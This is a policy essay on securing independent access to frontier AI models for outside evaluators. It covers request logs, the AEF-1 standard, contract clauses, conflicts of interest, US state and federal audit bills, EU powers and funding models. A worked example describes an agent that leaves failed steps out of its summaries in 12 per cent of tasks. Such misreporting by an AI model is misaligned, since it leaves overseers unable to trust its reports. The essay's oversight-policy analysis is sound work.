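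A public log of access requests could reveal limits on research that published papers don't mention. Each entry would record the date, who asked, the kind of access they wanted, the question they wanted to study and the company's decision. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant embedded evaluators' requests for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason with the evaluator. Including those reasons in the log would let others look for patterns across evaluators.

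Suppose a company grants 36 of 40 requests to test hacking skills but only 6 of 20 requests to examine how it monitors its own agents. Security concerns might explain the difference, because details of the monitoring could help an attacker. That explanation would be less convincing if the company had granted similar requests from evaluators who had never criticised it.

The log should also record unanswered requests. The team that studied red-teaming instructions could then have entered its requests, and others could have seen whether companies routinely ignored academics or had overlooked one message. Some entries would need to appear later or with less detail, because a request might reveal an unreleased model or a security weakness.

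Like the record that Transluce plans to publish, the log would omit requests that researchers dropped because they expected a refusal. Someone could estimate how many were dropped by asking researchers in confidence, before they apply, what access their best project would need, and then comparing the answers with the log. If 50 researchers wanted internal records but only ten requested them, the comparison would show 40 missing requests.

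## What can researchers do to stay independent while using company access?

Researchers have the most influence over the terms of access before they sign the agreement. Once they have found something alarming, they can't easily renegotiate who may delete it. They can use a published standard to check what the contract should cover.

### What AEF-1 covers

AEF-1 is a 19-page standard with a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The founding members also include METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Staff of the founding members helped to write it. They know where agreements go wrong, but they also have an interest in setting conditions they can meet.

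An evaluator needs enough access to support its conclusions. Before signing an access agreement, a researcher can list the claims the study might make and the access each one would require. Ordinary outputs are enough to show, for example, that an agent leaves failed steps out of its summaries. To argue that it does so on purpose, the researcher would probably need its raw chain of thought.

**Resources.** An evaluator needs enough time, staff and computing to finish. In the earlier cost estimate for agent tests, a $1,000 credit grant paid for 139 attempts. If the plan requires 250, the researcher should find the rest of the money before starting or plan a smaller study.

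The evaluator should decide what to test and how. The company can suggest questions, but the report should identify any that the company chose. AEF-1 also bars the company that provides the system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

Researchers need to disclose the terms of their access, any conflicts of interest and their methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's ISED, adds that evaluators should describe the context of their measurements well enough for readers to judge how far the results generalise.

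To report against the standard, an evaluator answers the checklist and publishes the answers with its findings. A researcher who can't meet a condition can still publish, as long as the answer makes that clear.

The checklist misses some conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that one question covers only staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer was accurately given as "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required. A researcher who relied on the checklist alone might not have disclosed them.

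### The clauses to negotiate

The example wording below draws on the arrangements described in earlier sections and on the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. A lawyer should adapt it.

| Point | Wording to seek | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access period | "The company will provide the named model version for 20 business days from the day the evaluator confirms that it works. A replacement version restarts the period." | The right to suspend access after a security breach, with written reasons |
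| Scope of review | "The company may request deletions only to protect trade secrets, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, and will give the reason for each." | Protection for real secrets |
| Deadline | "The company will reply within ten business days. After that, the evaluator may publish." | Time to check the draft |
| Conclusions | "The company may propose factual corrections. The evaluator decides whether to accept them and what to conclude." | The right to publish a rebuttal |
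| Disclosure | "The evaluator may publish these terms, list refused requests and describe what the company removed." | Descriptions that do not reveal the secret itself |
| Withdrawal | "If either side ends the work early, the evaluator may publish that fact and the date." | The right to leave |
| Future access | "The company will not refuse or reduce later access because of the evaluator's findings." | The right to refuse for security, cost or poor work |

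The first clause would have helped METR with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose checkpoint changed during testing. A company may not want a late checkpoint change to delay its launch by a month, so the researcher could instead ask for ten more days with the final version and the right to label the results preliminary.

The open letter calls for a "time-limited redaction process". This could mean a limit on how long the company has to review a draft or on how long its deletions last, so a contract should set both. Information about an unreleased product might stay secret until the launch, while the details of a working attack might have to stay secret indefinitely. If drafts are published automatically after the review deadline, the company worries that a missed email could put those attack details online. Limiting automatic publication to the evaluator's own results and verdict would prevent this.

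Researchers should also read the definition of confidential information. If it covers the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement, as it does in one of OpenAI's published extracts, it can cancel every right in the table. The disclosure clause should therefore begin "Despite any other term of this agreement".

If the company rejects some of these clauses, the right to describe the remaining restrictions is probably the most important one to keep, because it lets readers discount the findings accordingly. That right has to apply outside the report too, or a company with a veto could block the disclosure by blocking the report.

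The promise about future access is the hardest to enforce because a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for not addressing this pressure. The open letter's signatories ask for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Researchers would have firmer protection if they signed the next agreement before the company saw the current results, as Transluce could do with OpenAI.

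Companies often want stricter security in return for access, and they have good reason to. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A researcher can accept rules on devices, storage and breach reporting without giving the company any say over the findings.

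METR hired outside lawyers for its Frontier Risk Report, and Neal & Leroy (2026) describe advising it on how to structure the project and negotiate the agreements. University researchers can ask their contracts office for help. Independent testers may have neither, and a public standard helps them mainly by letting them point to terms that other evaluators have already asked for.

### Pay, credits and staff moves

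Contract terms can't remove an evaluator's own conflicts of interest. Transluce publishes an independence and transparency policy, and METR publishes its rules on funding. Both refuse payment for their work inside companies but accept free compute. During METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, the company supplied free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis.

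Stating what company credits paid for is more useful than only acknowledging them, because it shows how much the study depended on them. Losing the credits is a small threat to a study that would have gone ahead anyway, but if they paid for every test, the company could have ended the project by withdrawing them.

Staff moves are harder to handle because the field is small and former company employees often have the skills that evaluators need. Bak-Coleman notes that a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left the company. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Readers might have wanted to know about these ties, though neither case shows that anyone softened a finding.

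The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and audit roles. In a young field, a four-year ban would exclude many of the best-qualified people. A small group could instead disclose any tie from the past four years and keep people with very recent ties or current job talks away from the final judgements.

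An evaluator's ties to competitors of the company it assesses also matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. US heart associations that write medical guidelines go further by letting panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

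### A disclosure statement

Suppose a university team tests whether a company's agent, Model A, admits its failures. It gives the agent 500 tasks and finds that the agent's summary leaves out a failed step in 60 of them, or 12 per cent. The company supplied credits and asked the team to remove two passages. The team could publish this statement with the paper:

> The company gave the team a fixed version of Model A from 14 September to 9 October 2026. It refused the team's request for the model's raw chain of thought, so the study can't show whether the omissions were deliberate. The company provided $5,000 in credits, which covered 80 per cent of the computing, and a university grant paid for the rest and for all salaries. The team chose the question, the tasks and the scoring, and the company suggested no changes. The company received the draft on 19 October and replied on 28 October. It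 could request deletions but could not block publication. The team removed two passages. The first was three sentences on how the company selects agent transcripts for monitoring, for which the company cited security. This deletion does not affect the findings. The second was the omission rate in the company's own tests of an earlier model, for which the company cited trade secrets. The team's claim that the problem has grown worse depends on this figure, so readers can't check that claim. One team member worked for the company until March 2025 and did not score the results. The team has applied for access to the company's next model and has not received a decision.

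Readers can now treat the paper's two claims differently, because the paper can present the evidence for the 12 per cent rate, but only the team and the company have seen the figure behind the claim of a worsening trend. If the paper had said only that "the company reviewed this paper for confidentiality", readers could not have told the two claims apart.

In a longer report, researchers might need to list the important evidence that they can and cannot discuss, as METR did in a table in its November assessment of Anthropic. For its shorter review of Anthropic's risk report, METR confirmed that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

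### Ways to need the company less

Researchers can pay list price for tokens, so they have no credits to lose. At the earlier estimate of $1,800 for each model and setting, testing three similarly priced models at two settings would cost $10,800. A funded project could budget for that, but many doctoral students could not. Researchers who pay are still bound by the company's terms, and they can't buy access to unreleased models. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026 and still needs companies to grant it that access.

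Grants can also create ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members depend on charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, and that the same people appear across their boards and staff. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies. This is a reason to name donors and their known holdings, but a donor's shares are weak evidence about whether a particular result is sound.

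**Researchers can test several developers' models.** If a study covers four companies and one closes the team's account, the team can publish the other three sets of results and explain the gap. The computing costs roughly four times as much as for one company, and each company's model needs its own checks for filters and version changes. This approach works only for questions about models in general.

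**Replicating on open-weight models.** Researchers can study open-weight models without anyone's permission, but in late 2026 the best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. This gap matters little for studying how a kind of training produces deception, since the mechanism may also appear in weaker models, as it did with emergent misalignment. It matters much more for studying dangerous capabilities, because a newer closed model might be able to complete a cyberattack that an open-weight model can't.

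Even an open-weight model that matched the closed ones would leave some safety questions unanswered. Researchers could not use it to learn whether a company's filters work, what the company rewarded in training, how its staff respond to alarms, or what its unreleased models do. They would also have to pay for the chips to run it.

Researchers can make a study of a closed model partly repeatable by using an open-weight model alongside it. Suppose the team in the example also runs its 500 tasks on an open-weight model and finds omissions in 45 of them, or 9 per cent. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat that part of the study. If another group gets about 9 per cent too, readers have more reason to trust the method and therefore the 12 per cent figure for Model A, which they can't check directly once the company retires the model.

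**Declining access and saying why.** Apollo Research did a version of this with Claude Opus 4.6. Declining keeps an evaluator from lending its name to a weak study, but the evaluator loses the evidence it could have gathered, and the company may invite someone less demanding. If four of five qualified evaluators refuse a veto clause, the company can still get an outside assessment from the fifth if it accepts. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

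Refusing a company's access terms has more effect if the public hears about it, but companies often ask for a confidentiality agreement before they discuss terms. Researchers can publish their minimum conditions before talks begin. If the talks fail, they can point to those conditions without revealing what the company offered, unless the agreement also requires them to keep the talks themselves secret.

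## Can anyone other than the developer guarantee access?

A good contract protects a researcher only if the developer signs it, and the developer can choose someone else to test its next model. Governments could instead require developers to give outsiders access, or have a public body test the models. By December 2026, several governments had tried one of these approaches. Most of the new laws guarantee access for hired auditors or regulators but do little for academics whose questions a developer may not welcome.

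### Who picks and pays under the state laws

Several US laws rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems. California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving them. Under the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier, and verifiers have no right of access to models, documents or staff. A developer that wants an assessment chooses the verifier, negotiates access and may pay the market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

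The law could still widen access indirectly. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit done to the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to want an audit that a court would believe. The agency must also consider whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An evaluator that relies on free tokens from that company might fail this test, depending on how strictly the agency applies it.

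Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 creating a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The state sets the risk standards, so a developer can't choose lenient ones, but companies can decline to take part. Those that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether verifiers would be useful, and an Ohio bill would license them without requiring anyone to hire one.

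Illinois is the only US state with a law requiring outside audits of AI developers. From 1 January 2028, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will require developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

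The access clause mentions materials but not interviews with staff or use of the models, so a developer could argue that an audit of documents is enough. The auditor also checks only whether the company has complied with the Act, which mostly means following its own published safety framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test its models for hacking ability once a year. The auditor can report a skipped test, but a company that runs the test will pass even if yearly testing is far too infrequent.

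The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. This deadline prevents a company from shelving a bad report. Nothing in OpenAI's published contract extracts prevented that. But the company makes the redactions, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials may therefore be unable to check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

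New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement but later dropped it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes this to months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

### What a federal verifier could see

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would give auditors much deeper access. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which is roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In the version introduced in July, the process works as follows:

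1. The developer hires a verifier that the Commerce Department has licensed.
2. The verifier asks for unredacted records, systems and interviews with staff, and the developer must provide them promptly. It can impose security rules, but only narrow ones.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the department at the same time. The report must describe any significant limits on access.
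4. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.
5. If federal or participating state officials think a redaction is too broad, the department must review it within 30 days and can read the full report to do so.

The company and the government receive the report at the same time, so the company can't soften it before the government reads it. The verifier also judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only whether the company has followed the rules. A developer that refuses access faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A 60-day refusal could cost $60 million, which a company with billions in revenue might pay to hide something serious.

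The developer still chooses the verifier, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. Licensing can exclude the weakest evaluators, but it doesn't stop a company from shopping among the rest. In the earlier illustration, nine honest evaluators reported problems in 10 to 90 per cent of tests, depending on their methods. Suppose the department refuses to license the two most lenient. A developer that wants a mild verdict can still hire one that reports problems in 30 per cent of tests. If someone else assigned one of the remaining seven at random, the expected rate would be 60 per cent. The department could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, which would catch some leniency afterwards.

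The bill also defines the risks verifiers would look for as those that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It would not help someone studying everyday harms.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Some in the industry objected to its audits and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill would have blocked new state audit requirements, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of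 AI models*.

The bill's sponsors have since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious federal proposals, alongside a draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SI Force, a White House body, has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. That is much sooner than any deadline in the statutes, but a developer that hires its own auditor in under four weeks will probably choose one it already knows.

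### Europe's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator its own right of access to models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company complies with the law, or when the office is investigating a serious risk. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

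When the AI Office appoints an evaluator, the company can't choose who evaluates its model. This doesn't help researchers the office hasn't appointed, and the office decides which questions justify an evaluation. Its enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how companies respond to its demands or how quickly it can act.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, generally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger to the public. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Companies that follow the code have an easier way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

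After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable public version, including its raw chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings. They can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless disclosure would make the danger materially worse.

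On paper, the code addresses all four channels. It gives evaluators more to study, makes companies publish their selection criteria, bars retaliation and limits prepublication review. Its main weakness is that companies both write and apply the criteria. A company could reject a harsh evaluator for lacking experience that only previous invitations would have provided. The rule against retaliation is also harder to enforce when a company picks someone else the next year.

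### How researchers get data from online platforms

Regulators, rather than companies, could decide which researchers get access, as they do for large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to a national regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the research's funding and be able to protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the access must be necessary and proportionate to the research. The applicant must also promise to publish the results free of charge.

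If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request, and the platform has 15 days to object. It can object only if it doesn't have the data or if access would create serious security problems or expose confidential information. It must also propose an alternative, such as different data or another way to view it, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. If such a rule had covered the Ad Observatory team in 2021, Facebook could not have decided alone whether their research justified access.

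So far, a legal right hasn't guaranteed prompt access. A separate part of Article 40 requires platforms to let researchers collect public data, and it has applied to X since August 2023. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the rule, but X's case took more than two years, longer than the original GPT-5 will have been available.

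Researchers have only been able to apply for internal data since 29 October 2025, so it is too early to tell whether this route produces good research. Its rules cover platforms and search engines, and give no general right to study an AI model.

Under a similar law for AI, a university team could ask a regulator for a released model's raw chain of thought in order to study deception. The regulator would check the team's security before approving the request. If the company objected that the reasoning would help competitors copy the model, it could propose that the team read it on a company computer without making copies. If the regulator accepted, the team could do the study, and the company would have protected its secret without being able to block the research.

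This process would suit released models better than unreleased ones. The two 15-day periods for settling an objection would take a month, while many evaluators get a few days before a launch. A regulator could solve this by approving researchers and standard security rules in advance, so that a new model needed only a short check. Some tests, such as a hacking evaluation with weakened safeguards, would still need far stricter conditions than a study of a model's written reasoning.

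People who test products alone would not qualify, so they would still need the safe harbours discussed earlier.

### When a government withholds access

A public body can't protect researchers from losing access if another government can tell companies not to cooperate. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new leading model.

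The institute had a strong record, public funding and security-cleared staff, and none of its published findings seems to have caused the dispute. Its access depended on voluntary cooperation from US companies, so a request from Washington was enough to interrupt it. The institute could study the models once they were public, but it lost the chance to find problems while the companies could still delay the launch.

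The interruption was short. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the UK's AI minister lobbied for it. Britain had influence that a university or a smaller country might lack. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources or on other newspapers, and neither company had confirmed the original request when Kelly wrote.

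The episode could also affect what the institute publishes. If access depends on good relations with Washington, staff may hesitate to criticise a US company that the administration supports. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be the same kind of soft capture that a company can cause.

The US government had already limited who could use new models inside the country. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for officials to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. About 20 had approval, and OpenAI did not name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

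By July the government also had to approve the lists of organisations that could use the companies' most powerful hacking-related models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

Officials had a serious reason to act, because the models could help people attack computer networks. But Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." A government refusal may cut a researcher off from every leading US model at once, whereas a researcher refused by one company can try another. In this case, the government had also published no criteria for researchers to meet.

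The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with a procedure. To restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue an order stating the reasons. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the company could challenge the order in court. These limits would protect developers, and researchers would benefit only if the company fought the order. Congress could protect researchers directly by exempting approved evaluators from these orders, since evaluators may be most useful when a model seems dangerous.

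### Computers that AI companies don't control

Public computing gives researchers a source of compute other than AI companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, for example, has more than 5,000 advanced AI chips for researchers. A team with time on such a machine can run an open-weight model without an account or credits from the model's developer.

The earlier agent evaluation used about 2.5 billion tokens. A team with chips that together processed 20,000 tokens a second could run the whole evaluation in about 35 hours, even if the chips reprocessed earlier text at each step. That allocation would be far too small to train a leading model, but it would let a doctoral student run a study that a $1,000 credit grant would not cover.

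Public machines can't run closed models unless the developers hand over the parameters. Some public programmes also rely partly on companies, as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource does for its credits. A government could instead pay list prices on researchers' behalf, though the companies' terms of service would still apply.

The programme's managers choose which projects get time, so they could favour politically convenient topics or established universities. Programmes can reduce this risk by having scientists from outside the government score proposals, publishing the criteria and reserving some time for newcomers.

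### Separating the payer from the evaluator

A company that can choose and pay its evaluator can reward lenient evaluators with repeat business. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they didn't get the top grade. They propose a compulsory fund that developers would pay fees into. An administrator controlled by neither developers nor evaluators would assign the evaluators and pay them from the fund.

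Verifiers would bid by submitting a plan with their question, their methods and the access they needed. The administrator would choose among qualified bidders and rotate the work. A company could object to a verifier over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick the replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work and would not pay more for favourable findings or a longer list of failures, which would also reduce verifiers' temptation to exaggerate.

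A fund alone would not make a company share its records. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose an arbitration authority that could make binding decisions on access disputes. If evidence were still missing, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company would not get a favorable verdict by withholding documents.

Other industries already have parts of this system. US public companies must pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. In Britain, the financial regulator can appoint an expert to examine a firm at the firm's expense.

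Voluntary funds give a weaker guarantee than mandatory ones. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's moderation decisions. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. An AI fund that relied on donations would also depend on its donors once the first payment ran out.

Cost should not be a serious obstacle. If each assessment cost $3 million and five developers each needed two a year, the fund would need $30 million a year, or $6 million from each company. That is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly AI spending for a developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's top threshold.

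The harder problem is choosing verifiers fairly. If the administrator relied heavily on past performance, evaluators that companies had favoured for years would appear strongest, an effect Holman and Bruner described in science funding. Rotation would help, as would reserving part of the budget for new evaluators, which Kalkar and colleagues also recommend. Most of the bodies in their plan don't yet exist.

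### Security, trade secrets and the shortage of evaluators

Every additional person with access to an unreleased model could leak information or make a mistake, and the escapes during the 2026 hacking tests show that competent testers can cause harm. But a law that guarantees access could still restrict how evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to break into their systems. An AI company could show the most sensitive records to a few members of an audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

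Another proposal is to have AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share. This could work for counting how often a monitor raised an alarm, but a summary could leave out the one unusual record that mattered. If the company also supplied the summarising model, the auditor would have to test it on records with known contents.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators who mishandle secrets lose their licence and face legal penalties. They acknowledge that there is no tested consensus on how much protection the secrets need. Too little protection would discourage companies from sharing, and too much would let them withhold evidence. A binding decision by a neutral body would stop either side from resolving every doubtful case in its own favour, though the uncertainty would remain.

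The number of qualified evaluators limits some proposals more than others. If five companies each had two assessments a year, and each assessment took six people eleven weeks, the work would take 660 person-weeks, or about 14 full-time staff at 46 working weeks a year. Permanent teams of 20 at each company would take 100 people. A field of a few hundred specialists could probably staff either arrangement, although many of them are already busy and some have conflicts of interest.

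Kalkar and colleagues want to cover every risky use of AI, which would require many more people, including specialists in education, medicine and employment. They would phase in the requirements as the workforce grew. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract part of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the result. A small nonprofit that could test for biological risks but not audit a whole company could still take part.

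### Capture by officials or by a small club

A licensing system can shift an evaluator's dependence from the company to the government. In the earlier model of self-censorship, a 5 per cent risk of losing access worth 40 units meant an expected loss of 2. If a government licence were worth 100 units because no one could work without it, a 2 per cent risk of losing it would give the same expected loss. The evaluator might then soften findings that would embarrass officials, such as evidence that a model they had approved was unsafe.

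Regulators can reduce that fear by publishing the grounds for revoking a licence, giving written reasons and allowing appeals to an independent body. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards. This would make evaluators somewhat more independent of politicians, though whoever appointed the nonprofit's board could still influence it.

Industry could influence the rules too. California's law requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that officials don't, and competitors may expose each other's self-serving suggestions. But the companies may all prefer lenient criteria. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, which would give legislators a regular assessment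 from outside the licensing office.

The pool of evaluators also overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite. People who share friends, employers and ideas about AI risk may overlook the same problems, whoever pays them. Random assignment can't fix this if all the evaluators come from the same circle. A regulator could recruit from fields such as aviation safety and medical testing, and have a second team from a different background check some assessments.

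### How the proposals compare

The table rates each proposal on paper. For the bills and funding plans, the entries describe what would happen if governments adopted them.

| Proposal | Limits on what can be studied | Choice of who is let in | Self-censorship | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Developer still sets the access | Developer decides whether to hire a verifier and which one | Little change, since the developer can go elsewhere | Left to the contract |
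| Illinois's SB 315 | Opens the documents needed to check compliance | Developer picks and pays the auditor | Auditor can lose next year's contract | Developer redacts the report but must publish it within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Opens records, staff and systems, for catastrophic risks only | Developer picks from a licensed list | Verifier can lose the contract or the licence | Government gets the report at the same time as the developer and can review redactions |
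| EU AI Office's own evaluations | Opens models and source code, for questions the office chooses | Office appoints the experts | Company can't replace the experts, but the office can | Company has no veto over the office's findings |
| EU code of practice | Opens raw chains of thought and less restricted versions, for systemic risks | Company applies criteria that it publishes | Bars retaliation, which is hard to prove | Limits delays to 30 business days, with an exception for dangerous details |
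| A version of Article 40 for AI models | Opens what an approved study needs | Regulator vets the researchers | Company can't end access because of a finding | Researcher must publish, while protecting confidential information |
| Government testers under voluntary agreements | Can open unreleased models | Companies and governments can both refuse | Testers need the goodwill of both | Depends on the agreement |
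| Public computing | Opens everything about open-weight models and nothing about closed ones | Programme's managers choose the projects | No AI company's goodwill at stake | None by the developer |
| Compulsory fund with assigned verifiers | Needs an access law or a binding arbitrator | Fund's administrator assigns the verifier | Company can't withhold the next job, but the administrator can | Company can reply and protect secrets but can't suppress findings |
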